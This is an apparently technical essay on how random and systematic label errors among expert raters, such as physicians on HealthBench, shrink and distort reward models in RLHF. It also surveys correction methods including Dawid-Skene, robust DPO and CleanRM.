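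Overlapping ratings give a more direct estimate of the error rate, by the same reasoning as in the budget example. Two raters who err independently with probability $e$ disagree at a rate of $2e(1-e)$, so the 22.5% disagreement among HealthBench's physicians implies an error rate of about 13%.

HealthBench's physicians marked single replies against criteria and didn't choose between two, so this example is only an illustration. Suppose reply A meets a criterion, reply B doesn't, and a physician has a 13% chance of marking each one wrongly. Both marks are right about 76% of the time, which puts A ahead. One mark is wrong about 22% of the time, which produces a tie. Both are wrong less than 2% of the time, which puts B ahead. Errors in rubric marks therefore tend to erase a difference between two replies, whereas a flipped preference reverses it.

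The 13% figure is also based on the assumption that every case is equally hard. If physicians never erred on 55% of cases and guessed on the other 45%, they would still disagree on 22.5% of cases, but their average error rate would be 22.5%.

### Random flips shrink the reward gap

Let $p$ be the probability that an expert intends to choose answer A over answer B. If random slips reverse a share $e$ of the labels, the recorded preference for A is

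$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

Suppose response A lists the warning signs of a heart attack, response B leaves them out, and experts intend to choose A 90% of the time. With a flip rate of 20%, the recorded preference for A is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.74. In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap that matches a preference of $p$ is $\ln(p/(1-p))$, so the gap falls by about half, from 2.20 to 1.05. A still scores higher than B, as it would at any flip rate below 50%.

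| Intended preference | Intended gap | Recorded preference, 20% flips | Learned gap | Share of gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.530 | 0.12 | 60% |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.650 | 0.62 | 56% |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.740 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.794 | 1.35 | 29% |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.799 | 1.38 | 20% |

The clearest preferences shrink the most, because when 20% of votes are flipped, no answer can win more than 80% of the recorded votes. This caps the learned gap in reward at 1.39. A good reply would then outscore an incomplete one by 1.05 and one with a lethal dose by 1.38, although the experts intended the second gap to be three times as large as the first. The reward model keeps the replies in order but loses most of the information about how severe the errors are.

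Experiments support the basic prediction. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models of two sizes on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of about 160,800 pairs of chatbot replies labelled for helpfulness or harmlessness. Wu randomly reversed up to half of the labels. The average reward gap on the test pairs halved at a flip rate of about 16% for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Accuracy, the share of test pairs that the model put in the labelled order, barely changed. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) had reported a similar pattern on several public datasets, where reward models ranked answers almost as well after random flips but their predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5. Wu summarises that earlier result as robustness to flip rates below 30% to 40%.

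### Why a small dataset makes this worse

The recorded preference of 0.74 is an average over many labels, but a small dataset may contain only a few labels on any one kind of choice. Suppose there are three votes on whether a reply should list the warning signs. With an intended preference of 0.90 and no flips, the majority favours the worse reply 3% of the time. With 20% flips, this rises to 17%. Eleven votes would reduce it to 4%, still higher than with three votes and no flips.

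Most expert datasets have only one or two votes per item, and a large reward model can fit each vote, including the mistaken ones. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes this as a tendency to memorise erroneous patterns, which then obscure what raters actually prefer.

Label noise seems to matter less in much larger datasets. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels differed from their noiseless versions, yet the trend predicted by the paper's theory still appeared, with a slightly looser fit. The theory predicts this trend for noisy labels only when there are enough comparisons, and the paper suggests that the noise would average out with more samples. A developer who can afford 3,000 physician comparisons has a hundredth as many labels as the simulation used.

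Clear preferences reduce the amount of data needed. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, study how much true reward a developer loses by always picking the answer with the highest estimated reward. They call this loss the regret and prove that it is at most

$$\text{regret} \le c\,\left(\lVert \hat r - r^* \rVert^2\right)^{1/(3-2\alpha)}$$

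Here $\hat r$ is the learned reward, $r^*$ is the true one, and $c$ is a constant. The parameter $\alpha$ describes how clearly raters prefer the best answer. It is 0 if many preferences may be close to even, and it approaches 1 if nearly all of them are clear.

When $\alpha$ is 0, the exponent is one third, so the squared error must fall to an eighth of its value to halve the limit on regret. When $\alpha$ is close to 1, the squared error only has to fall by about half. This limit describes the worst case, so it doesn't predict how any particular medical reward model will do. But it suggests that developers need more comparisons on questions where experts are nearly evenly divided, which are also the questions where each label is least reliable.

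### Errors that cluster on hard items

Physicians disagree far more on some items than on others, so a uniform flip rate is a simplification. In HealthBench, they disagreed on 13.2% of cases when the prompt left no uncertainty and on 28.0% when it lacked information. If their errors are independent, these rates correspond to flip rates of about 7% and 17%. Under the earlier rule, a label with flip rate $e$ is worth $(1-2e)^2$ of a perfect one, which gives 0.74 for a clear prompt and 0.44 for an incomplete one.

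Physicians disagree more often about borderline replies. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians split on 1.9% of cases when the reply's average pass rate was above 94%, and on 38.5% when it was below 50%. Their measure of quality exaggerates this difference.

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) models this pattern mathematically, with the flip probability highest near the boundary between preferring one answer and preferring the other. Suppose experts would choose the better reply 95% of the time in a clear pair and 60% of the time in a close one, with flip rates of 5% and 35%. The learned reward gap for the clear pair falls from 2.94 to 2.25, about three-quarters of its original size. For the close pair, it falls from 0.41 to 0.12, about 30% of its original size.

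This matters because a well-trained policy usually has to choose between replies of similar quality, where the reward model's guidance is weakest. For example, a tutor that already avoids giving the answer away still has to choose between a guiding question and a hint, as in the problem about Jason's drive.

It is less clear how much harm these errors do compared with the same number of random flips. Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, and separately on the 30% with the largest. Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed what the reward models had learned, while reversing the clear pairs left it largely intact. With the close pairs reversed, the smaller model ordered 40% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, compared with 23% when the clear pairs were reversed.

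Yet Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, found no significant difference between uniform flips and flips that fell mostly on close pairs. They trained policies directly on the labels with DPO, so the two studies measured different things. Their noise was also milder. The chance of a flip on a close pair approached one half but never exceeded it, so the labels were still right more often than wrong. Wu reversed every close pair, so those labels consistently gave the wrong order.

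When experts hesitate between two good replies, their errors probably resemble the noise that Gao and colleagues added. An error that most experts share, such as overlooking a missing follow-up plan in a fluent answer, is closer to what Wu tested. Both kinds occur on subtle items, but collecting more labels corrects only the errors that come from hesitation.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) appears to contradict Wu. It found that the 20% of pairs with the weakest preferences made the reward model worse, and that reversing their labels improved it. The results may differ because the studies chose their pairs differently. *Secrets of RLHF* reports that its measure of preference strength picks out incorrect labels, so reversing them would correct many mistakes. The labels on Wu's close pairs may have been right more often than not.

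Training only on clear cases has had mixed results. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) found that a reward model learned more from the half of its pairs that were easiest to fit than from the hardest or most ambiguous half. But when *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* trained a reward model only on the pairs with the strongest preferences, the model soon fitted them perfectly and learned surface patterns. The tutoring reward model trained partly on pairs of expert and novice replies had a similar weakness.

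### When experts hold different standards

Random slips tend to cancel out as the data grow, but a difference in standards doesn't. Suppose a user writes that he feels hopeless. Reply A is warm and invites him to say more. Reply B is cooler but asks directly whether he has thought about suicide. In this invented case, 60% of experts mildly prefer A, with a reward gap of 2, so they choose it 88% of the time. The other 40% think A's omission could do serious harm. Their gap is −6, and they choose A only about once in 400 comparisons. The pooled preference for A is

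$$0.6 \times 0.881 + 0.4 \times 0.002 \approx 0.53$$

The reward model therefore scores A slightly higher than B, with a gap of about 0.12. The mean of the experts' own gaps is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−6) = −1.2, which clearly favours B.

A vote records only which reply an expert chose, not how strongly they preferred it. If the objectors thought A was ten times worse, with a gap of −60, the pooled preference would still be 0.53. Ten thousand more votes from the same mix of experts would only confirm it. But if 55% of the experts belonged to the first group instead of 60%, the pooled preference would fall to 0.49 and the reward model would favour B.

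The mean gap of −1.2 is the better guide only if the gaps measure severity on a scale that all the experts share. In the Bradley-Terry model, a large gap means that an expert chooses the same reply very consistently. She may do so because the other reply is dangerous, or because the chosen one is slightly but obviously better.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a general account of this problem. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, her mood or the instructions she followed. They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on such data ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from the theory of voting. In its usual form, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every rival placed below it. For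 a set of answers $\mathcal{A}$, the Borda count of answer $a$ is its average chance of winning a comparison:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

The order of two replies can therefore depend on a third. Suppose the experts now vote with complete consistency, and we add reply C, which asks about suicidal thoughts, but clumsily. From best to worst, the 60% rank the replies A, B, C, and the 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each reply wins.

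| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

With only A and B in the data, A gets the higher reward because 60% of experts prefer it. Adding C gives B the highest reward, because every expert prefers B to C. The fitted Bradley-Terry rewards are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, so the reward model predicts that 42% of experts would choose A over B, although 60% did. A developer who thinks B is the safer reply might welcome this change, but it depends entirely on C being included in the data.

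The result also gives raters a reason to misreport. If the 60% falsely placed C above B, B's average would drop to 0.4 and A would rank first. Physicians paid to compare replies probably have little interest in doing this, though a professional group with a stake in the outcome might.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that if the hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every answer, the reward model usually still ranks answers by their mean value to the raters. This assumption fits unsteady judgment fairly well, but not experts who agree about B and are deeply divided about A. The researchers prove that in such cases no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the ranking by mean value, even with unlimited data.

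In their example, a company trains a chatbot to help high school students apply to college, and its customers are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to replies that leave it out. The majority gains a little convenience, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

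The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real preference data usually contain only a few answers per prompt, so a reward model has to generalise from similar answers to other prompts. The Borda count is therefore a guide to the direction of the error, but the exact scores will differ.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on HH-RLHF, where raters judged some pairs of replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each part and a third on both, with no indication of which instruction the raters had followed. They then gave the models pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

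| Training labels | Scored the harmful reply higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model kept most of its accuracy on helpfulness but scored the harmful reply higher nearly seven times as often as the model trained on harmlessness alone. Two psychiatrists with different priorities could affect a shared reward model similarly, though their standards would overlap more than these two sets of instructions did.

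### Noisy test labels hide good and bad models

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out labels from the same raters, so the test has errors too. Suppose a reward model picks the truly better answer 90% of the time and 20% of the test labels are random flips. The model matches a label when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

If 20% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect reward model would score 80%. A model that is right 90% of the time would score 74%, and one that is right 95% of the time would score 77%, so the five-point difference in their true accuracy shrinks to three points. A developer who tests both models on the same pairs would need about 2.8 times as many pairs to detect the difference as with error-free labels.

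Someone who knows that the flip rate is 20% can recover the true accuracy of 90% by subtracting 0.20 from the measured accuracy of 0.74 and dividing by 0.60. But the result depends heavily on the assumed flip rate. For the same measured accuracy, a rate of 15% implies a true accuracy of 84%, and a rate of 25% implies 98%.

Taking the majority of three labels reduces the flip rate from 20% to about 10% and raises the model's measured accuracy to 82%. Collecting three labels per item may be a poor use of a training budget, but it makes more sense for a small test set that developers will reuse many times.

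Shared errors are worse because they can make a less accurate reward model score higher. Suppose that in 20% of all pairs the shorter reply is better but experts prefer the longer one, and that they label the rest correctly. A reward model that matched the experts' choices exactly would score 100% against their labels, while one that always chose the better reply would score 80%.

Borgohain and Mariathas cite work on medical AI in which the reference labels were only 70% reproducible, so the AI's measured agreement could range from 40% to 100%. If two panels agree on 70% of cases and a system matches 70% of the first panel's labels, its agreement with the second panel could be anywhere in that range, depending on how many of its errors fall on cases where the panels differ.

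Borgohain and Mariathas also argue that GPT-4.1's score of 0.709 as HealthBench's marker reflects disagreement among physicians more than a weakness in the model. This is only partly convincing, because a marker that does about as well as a second physician could still make many errors. If each physician had an independent error rate of 13%, a second physician would match the first one's mark 77.5% of the time, while an error-free marker would match it 87% of the time.

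Noisy test labels may also explain why Wu saw so little change in accuracy. Flipping 10% of the training labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But HH-RLHF's annotators had agreed with its researchers on only about 63% of pairs. If annotators and researchers made errors independently and at the same rate, about a quarter of the test labels were wrong, which would hide about half of any real drop in accuracy. Wu also found that the smaller model ordered 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels when 10% of the training labels were flipped, and 20% differently when 30% were flipped. Some of this difference may be ordinary variation between training runs, but the results suggest that accuracy alone misses much of the change.

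### What happens when researchers add noise

Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from *Beyond Binary Preferences*, in which Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 8,700 training pairs labeled from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). They replaced some labels with random ones and tested the model on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two public sets of better and worse replies. With half of the labels random, mean accuracy on RewardBench fell only from 0.843 to 0.757.

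| Labels replaced at random | Labels reversed (approximate) | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

Replacing half of the labels reversed only about 21% of them, because just three of the seven possible labels favour the opposite reply. Another 7% became ties, and the rest still favoured the original reply, though often with the wrong strength. Errors rose from about 16% to 24% of test pairs, which is a larger relative change than the drop in accuracy.

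The average combines tasks that were affected differently. On safety questions, accuracy fell only from 0.897 to 0.878. On difficult chat pairs, it fell from 0.728 to 0.636 and dropped further at each higher level of noise, which fits the expectation that noise affects subtle distinctions most. Accuracy on reasoning fell furthest, from 0.804 to 0.619, but that result is hard to trust because a model trained entirely on random labels scored 0.668 on the same questions.

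Afsharrad and colleagues also shifted labels by one step, which they call systematic noise. Accuracy was still 0.846 when they shifted every label. However, they chose the direction of each shift at random, and one step can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it. The test shows that a reward model can tolerate small errors in preference strength, but it didn't cover cases where one expert is consistently stricter than another or where two experts want opposite things.

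Gao and colleagues found much greater harm in their experiments with DPO. They measured how often a larger reward model, which they treated as ground truth, scored the trained policy's answers higher than the starting model's. When the flip rate was below 30%, raising it by ten percentage points lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at a flip rate of 45%, but it made the policy slightly worse at 50%.

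These results are compatible with the milder ones. A win rate measures a policy's answers and can change much faster than a reward model's accuracy. The steepest losses also occurred at flip rates above 40%, where little signal remains. Afsharrad and colleagues reversed only about a fifth of the labels in their headline result. Gao and colleagues put the noise in commonly used preference data at 20% to 40%, so many real datasets would fall below the flip rates that caused the steepest losses.

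*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports that when flips depended on the item, accuracy fell rapidly as the share of flipped preferences rose. This happened with both DPO and SimPO, another method that trains the policy directly on preferences.

Noise can also change what a reward model relies on. In Wu's experiments, longer answers tended to score slightly higher even with the original labels, with a correlation of 0.16, and this rose to 0.29 when 30% of the labels were flipped. Even a model trained on pure noise didn't rank answers at random, and its scores had a rank correlation with length of 0.39. A medical reward model trained on a few contradictory labels might therefore learn to favour long replies, even if none of the physicians who supplied the labels did.

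### How well injected noise represents experts

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the standard procedure for these experiments, in which researchers swap the preferred and rejected answers in a fixed share of pairs chosen at random. The paper presents this as a model of human labels that are "often noisy, subjective, or contradictory".

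This model is reasonable for the noisy part of the disagreement. A tired physician may click on the wrong reply, and she is about as likely to do so on one pair as on another. But unsteady judgment is less evenly spread across cases, as the pathologists' trouble with atypia showed.

Randomly flipping preference labels is a poor model of raters who hold contradictory standards. The split between psychiatrists A and C over boundaries is too regular to come from any plausible amount of random flipping, and more ratings from both wouldn't remove it. Experiments with random flips therefore probably understate how much disagreement harms a reward model on contested criteria such as disclosure. They are more informative about criteria that experts interpret in the same way but sometimes misjudge.

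The labels in these experiments contained errors even before the added flips. If HH-RLHF started with a flip rate of about 25%, adding 20% random flips would raise it to about 35%. The results would then show the effect of adding noise to already noisy data, and may understate the benefit of starting with good labels.

The experiments by Wu, Afsharrad and colleagues, and Gao and colleagues used general chat, summaries and other everyday requests, without labels from physicians or teachers. Borgohain and Mariathas studied real disagreement among physicians but didn't train a reward model. Buckley and colleagues trained a judge on physicians' real scores, but their tests don't show how much better it would have been with cleaner labels.

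HealthBench's 60,896 marks would allow a more direct test. Researchers could train one reward model on cases where the physicians agreed and another on an equal number of cases that include disputed ones, then test both on new replies marked by a larger panel. The two sets of training cases would need to be similarly difficult, since cases on which physicians agree are probably easier to learn from for other reasons too.

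## Training methods that correct for or preserve disagreement

Developers who can't get experts to agree can still change how a reward model learns from the experts' ratings. Some methods try to recover one correct label from several conflicting ones. Others preserve the disagreement and leave the developer to decide how to handle it.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) says the usual procedure assumes that each rater has a preference, that the rating task captures it, and that combining the ratings of people who disagree recovers the true signal. The paper argues that these assumptions hold for some ratings but not others. A rating may reflect a stable preference, a weak one that depends on context, or no preference at all. The right method therefore depends on why the experts disagree, as well as on which ratings the developer can afford.

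| Method | What it assumes | Data it needs | Can scarce experts supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating each rater's errors | One true label, and raters who err at their own rates | Three or more ratings on some items | Only if the developer plans the overlap |
| Correcting the loss | One true label, reversed at a known rate | A good estimate of the flip rate | Roughly, from a few hundred repeated ratings |
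| Filtering | Wrong labels stand out from the rest | Many similar items | Doubtful |
| Correcting item by item | Each item has its own flip rate | A set of trusted labels | Perhaps, at a high price |
| Soft labels | The split between raters is informative | Several ratings per item | Seldom |
| Predicting a distribution of scores | Experts' scores can form separate groups | Individual scores on many items | Only by pooling similar items |
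| Separate reward models | Each rater or school has its own standard | Raters' identities and many ratings from each | For a few raters |

### Estimating each rater's errors

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each clinician's error rates when several clinicians record the same fact about a patient and nobody knows the true answer. Their first example used anaesthetists' assessments of patients. The model assigns every item a hidden true category and every rater an error matrix, a table that gives, for each true category, how often the rater chooses each possible category.

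For physicians marking whether replies meet a criterion, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Guess how likely each reply is to meet the criterion, for example by taking the share of its physicians who chose "met".
2. Treat those guesses as correct and work out each physician's error matrix.
3. Treat the error matrices as correct and revise the guess for each reply, giving more weight to physicians who make fewer errors.
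4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Let $T_{ik}$ be the current probability that reply $i$ truly belongs to category $k$, and $y_{ij}$ the mark that physician $j$ gave it. Step 2 estimates how often physician $j$ chooses mark $l$ when the truth is $k$, using the replies she marked:

$$\theta_{jkl} = \frac{\sum_i T_{ik}\,[y_{ij}=l]}{\sum_i T_{ik}}$$

The bracket is 1 if she chose $l$ and 0 otherwise. Step 2 also sets $\pi_k$, the overall share of category $k$, to the average of $T_{ik}$. Step 3 then applies Bayes' rule:

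$$T_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{m} \pi_{m} \prod_j \theta_{j,m,y_{ij}}}$$

Suppose 70% of replies meet a criterion. One careful physician marks 95% of replies correctly, whether they meet it or not. Two lenient colleagues pass 90% of the good replies but also half of the bad ones. If the careful physician fails a reply and the other two pass it, the probability that it meets the criterion is

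$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.05 \times 0.9 \times 0.9}{0.7 \times 0.05 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.95 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.28$$

A majority vote would have passed the reply, but the algorithm considers it more likely to have failed.

This only works if physicians rate the same replies. If one physician passes 90% of her replies and another passes 60% of a different set, the first may be lenient or may have seen better replies. Two ratings per reply don't fully solve the problem either. HealthBench's physicians chose "met" 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases. If we treat them as equally accurate, with two per case, very different explanations fit those figures exactly:

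| Replies that truly meet the criterion | Good replies wrongly failed | Bad replies wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 46% |
| 77% | 9% | 30% |
| 86% | 13% | 13% |

Two ratings per reply can't establish whether physicians miss 13% of failures or nearly half of them, which a developer concerned about dangerous replies needs to know. Rotating the pairs of physicians doesn't solve this, although it does show which physicians are more accurate if each one is equally likely to err on good and bad replies. Three ratings of the same reply provide the missing information. HealthBench has roughly 1,800 cases with three or more physicians, or only about 30 ratings for each of its 186 physicians.

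Medical datasets in which more than one rater labels the same item often use only two. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test of models that score medical reasoning step by step, had two physicians independently annotate a shared subset of 1,000 items. For the released labels, a second physician checked the first one's work, and no third physician ruled on disagreements. The shared subset can be used to measure how often physicians disagree, but estimating how often they miss an error requires further assumptions.

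The algorithm is also unreliable when a rater has few ratings. If a physician happened to catch all ten of the bad replies she saw, the algorithm would estimate her miss rate as zero. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, note that the original method often produces error rates of exactly 0 or 1, which are seldom plausible. Their software starts from a weak assumption that raters are right 60% of the time, which carries the weight of about eight ratings. Ten catches out of ten would then give an estimate of about 82%. A hierarchical version also assumes that raters resemble each other, so the estimate for a physician with few ratings also draws on her colleagues' ratings. This makes it a better fit for expert data than the 1979 version.

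### When a different standard looks like an error

Pullin and colleagues say the aim is to estimate an item's true category "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined", but many judgments of health advice have no meaningful and well-defined true category.

Five experts might compare many pairs of replies like the earlier two to the user who feels hopeless, one warm and the other asking directly about suicide. If three experts always chose the warm reply and two always chose the direct one, the Dawid-Skene algorithm, starting from the majority's choices, would give the three an error rate of zero and the two an error rate of 100%. Because a rater who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, the algorithm would then count the two experts' votes for the direct reply as evidence for the warm one. Averaging the votes would at least record that 40% of the experts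 preferred the direct reply.

Newer methods for language models still assume a single true preference. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) repeatedly estimates each rater's reliability and the hidden true preference, then gives more weight in training to the comparisons estimated to be more reliable. The paper proposes this method for resolving conflicting ratings on "controversial or subjective topics", where a single true preference is least likely to exist.

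Another approach adds a reliability number to the Bradley-Terry formula. If rater $j$ has reliability $\beta_j$, she prefers A with probability

$$P_j(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta_j (r_A - r_B)}}$$

For a reward gap of 1.1, a rater with a $\beta$ of 2 chooses the better reply 90% of the time, and one with a $\beta$ of 0.5 chooses it 63% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics, points out that a rater's $\beta$ stays the same in every context. A single $\beta$ can't describe the psychiatrist who was the strictest of three on disclosure and the most lenient on harm, or a physician expert in heart disease but not depression.

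*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) tries to separate competence from preference in clinicians' decisions to override an AI system's advice. In its example, an inexperienced nurse practitioner rejects a diabetes drug because she doesn't know it well, and an experienced internist rejects it because of the patient's potassium level. The recorded decision is the same, but only the internist's gives much information about what the patient needs. The paper therefore includes the clinician's capability in its model. The distinction is sound, but applying it requires measuring capability by more than agreement with the majority.

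### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

A developer who knows how often labels are reversed can correct for it without knowing who made the errors. *Provably Robust DPO* replaces the usual training penalty, or loss, with a combination of the loss on the recorded label and the loss on its reverse. For a flip rate of $e$,

$$\hat L = \frac{(1-e)\,L_{\text{recorded}} - e\,L_{\text{reversed}}}{1-2e}$$

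The recorded label matches the intended one with probability $1-e$ and is reversed with probability $e$. On average, the loss on the intended label therefore has a weight of $\left((1-e)^2 - e^2\right)/(1-2e)$, which equals 1, and the loss on the wrong label cancels out. The formula works for both reward models and direct preference optimisation (DPO).

In the earlier example about heart attack warning signs, random flips at a 20% rate lowered the recorded preference for the better reply from 0.90 to 0.74 and the reward gap from 2.20 to 1.05. The corrected loss restores both values if the developer assumes the right flip rate.

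| Assumed flip rate | Preference after correction | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 20% (correct) | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 25% | 0.98 | 3.89 |
| 30% | more than 1 | grows without limit |

A guess that is too low leaves part of the damage in place, while one that is too high makes the reward model far too confident. With a guess of 30%, the formula's target preference exceeds 100%, so training can always lower the loss by widening the gap between the two responses' scores.

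Estimating the flip rate from disagreement between physicians tends to make it too high. Two physicians would agree on these replies 61.5% of the time, which the formula from the budget calculations converts to an error rate of 26%. Correcting at that rate gives a preference of 100%, because the calculation counts the 10% who really wanted the other reply as mistaken. Asking the same physician to rate some pairs twice would give a safer estimate, as long as her view is stable and she doesn't remember her first answer. Even with 300 repeated pairs, the estimate could fall anywhere from about 16% to 25%, and the learned gap from 1.7 to 3.7.

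The correction also works only on average, which is a problem when most pairs have one label. The ordinary loss barely falls further once the reward model strongly favours the recorded answer. With the corrected loss and a flip rate of 20%, the loss on a single label is −1.7 when the gap between the two answers' rewards is 5 and −3.3 when it is 10, and it keeps falling as the gap grows. If a large model can fit each pair separately, the corrected loss would therefore push it harder towards every recorded label, including the wrong ones. Developers would have to stop training early or cap the gap.

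A milder alternative, conservative DPO, adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it:

$$\bar L = (1-e)\,L_{\text{recorded}} + e\,L_{\text{reversed}}$$

At a flip rate of 20%, a single label can move the predicted preference no further than 80%, so one vote can't make the model certain. But this also shrinks gaps that noise has already shrunk. In the heart attack example, the gap would drop from 1.05 to 0.59. This tradeoff may be worthwhile when each pair has only one or two labels.

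Neither version recovers the information lost to labeling errors. *Provably Robust DPO* gives an upper bound on the trained policy's error that is proportional to $1/(1-2e)$, where $e$ is the fraction of labels flipped, and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. At a flip rate of 20%, 3,000 comparisons give the same guarantee as 1,080 clean ones.

The paper reports that its robust correction beat both ordinary and conservative DPO on film reviews and HH-RLHF. *Two Minds Better Than One* later found less favourable results when it applied the same corrections to reward models and averaged their accuracy over five tests. With 20% of labels flipped, the ordinary model scored 67.8%, the conservative one 69.9% and the robust one 70.0%. With 40% flipped, both corrected models did slightly worse than the ordinary one, even though the flips were uniform and random, as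 the corrections assume. The original labels also contained errors, so the true flip rate was probably higher than the rate the researchers added.

### Filtering and robust training

A developer can also try to find wrong labels and leave them out. *Two Minds Better Than One* trains two reward models that select data for each other. In each batch, each model picks the pairs on which it has the lowest loss, and the other model trains on them. A single model that ignored the labels it fit worst would keep the labels that match its own mistakes. Both models start with easy pairs and move on to harder ones. The researchers discarded 20% of each batch, or 30% when they had flipped 40% of the labels.

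With 40% of the preference labels flipped, using two reward models raised accuracy on RewardBench from 64.4% to 74.4%. A single model that filtered its own data reached 67.6%, so the second model seems to matter. The two models also outperformed the ordinary one by about four points when no labels were flipped, which the researchers attribute to errors already in the data.

SelectiveRM, the method in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, looks for labels that conflict with those of similar items. It uses optimal transport, which matches two sets of points so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. Here the sets are the recorded labels and the reward model's predictions, and the mismatch is larger when the two answers differ in meaning or the label differs from the prediction. SelectiveRM leaves the worst matches out, so those labels don't affect training.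 The share it leaves out should roughly equal the flip rate.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use the same matching idea to correct labels instead of discarding them. CleanRM needs a small set of trusted labels and a large set of noisy ones, each recording whether a single answer was good or bad. It learns to predict two error rates for every answer: $\mu$, the chance that raters record a good answer as bad, and $\nu$, the chance that they record a bad answer as good. Training adjusts these predictions until the repaired noisy labels resemble the trusted labels on similar answers. For an answer recorded as good, the reward model then uses the loss

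$$\tilde L = \frac{(1-\nu)\,L_{\text{good}} - \mu\,L_{\text{bad}}}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

If $\mu$ and $\nu$ are equal and the same for every item, this is the correction from robust DPO. On HelpSteer, a dataset of answers that people rated for helpfulness, replacing the separate error rates with one overall rate lowered R² from 0.343 to 0.100. R² is the share of variation in the test labels that the reward model explains.

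| Method | Dataset | Artificial errors | Ordinary reward model | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Two Minds Better Than One* | Average of five tests | 20% of labels, at random | 67.8% accuracy | 74.2% |
| *Two Minds Better Than One* | Average of five tests | 40% of labels, at random | 62.8% accuracy | 68.2% |
| SelectiveRM | HelpSteer | Varied by item | R² 0.087 | 0.308 |
| SelectiveRM | PKU-SafeRLHF | Varied by item | R² 0.642 | 0.772 |
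| CleanRM | HelpSteer | Varied by item | R² −0.187 | 0.343 |
| CleanRM | UltraFeedback | Varied by item | R² 0.383 | 0.483 |
| CleanRM | PKU-SafeRLHF | Varied by item | R² 0.652 | 0.803 |

In their own comparison, Pan and colleagues found that CleanRM had a higher R² on all three datasets than SelectiveRM and 19 other methods for handling noisy labels. Its lead over the best of them was modest, at 0.013 to 0.052. But its average absolute error on HelpSteer was 0.163, worse than one competitor's 0.076.

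Pan and colleagues set aside 5% of the training data as trusted labels. HelpSteer has about 28,000 labels, UltraFeedback 98,000 and PKU-SafeRLHF 118,000, so the trusted sets had roughly 1,400 to 5,900 labels if the researchers used all the data. CleanRM still did well on UltraFeedback with a fifth of its trusted set, or about 1,000 labels. But if three physicians had to judge each answer before a developer trusted its label, 1,000 labels would require 3,000 ratings, the whole budget in the earlier example.

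CleanRM also has to predict which answers are more likely to have rating errors. That was feasible in the experiments because Pan and colleagues generated the errors from another reward model's predictions. Physicians' disagreements may be much harder to predict, because the best predictor of disagreement on HealthBench did little better than guessing.

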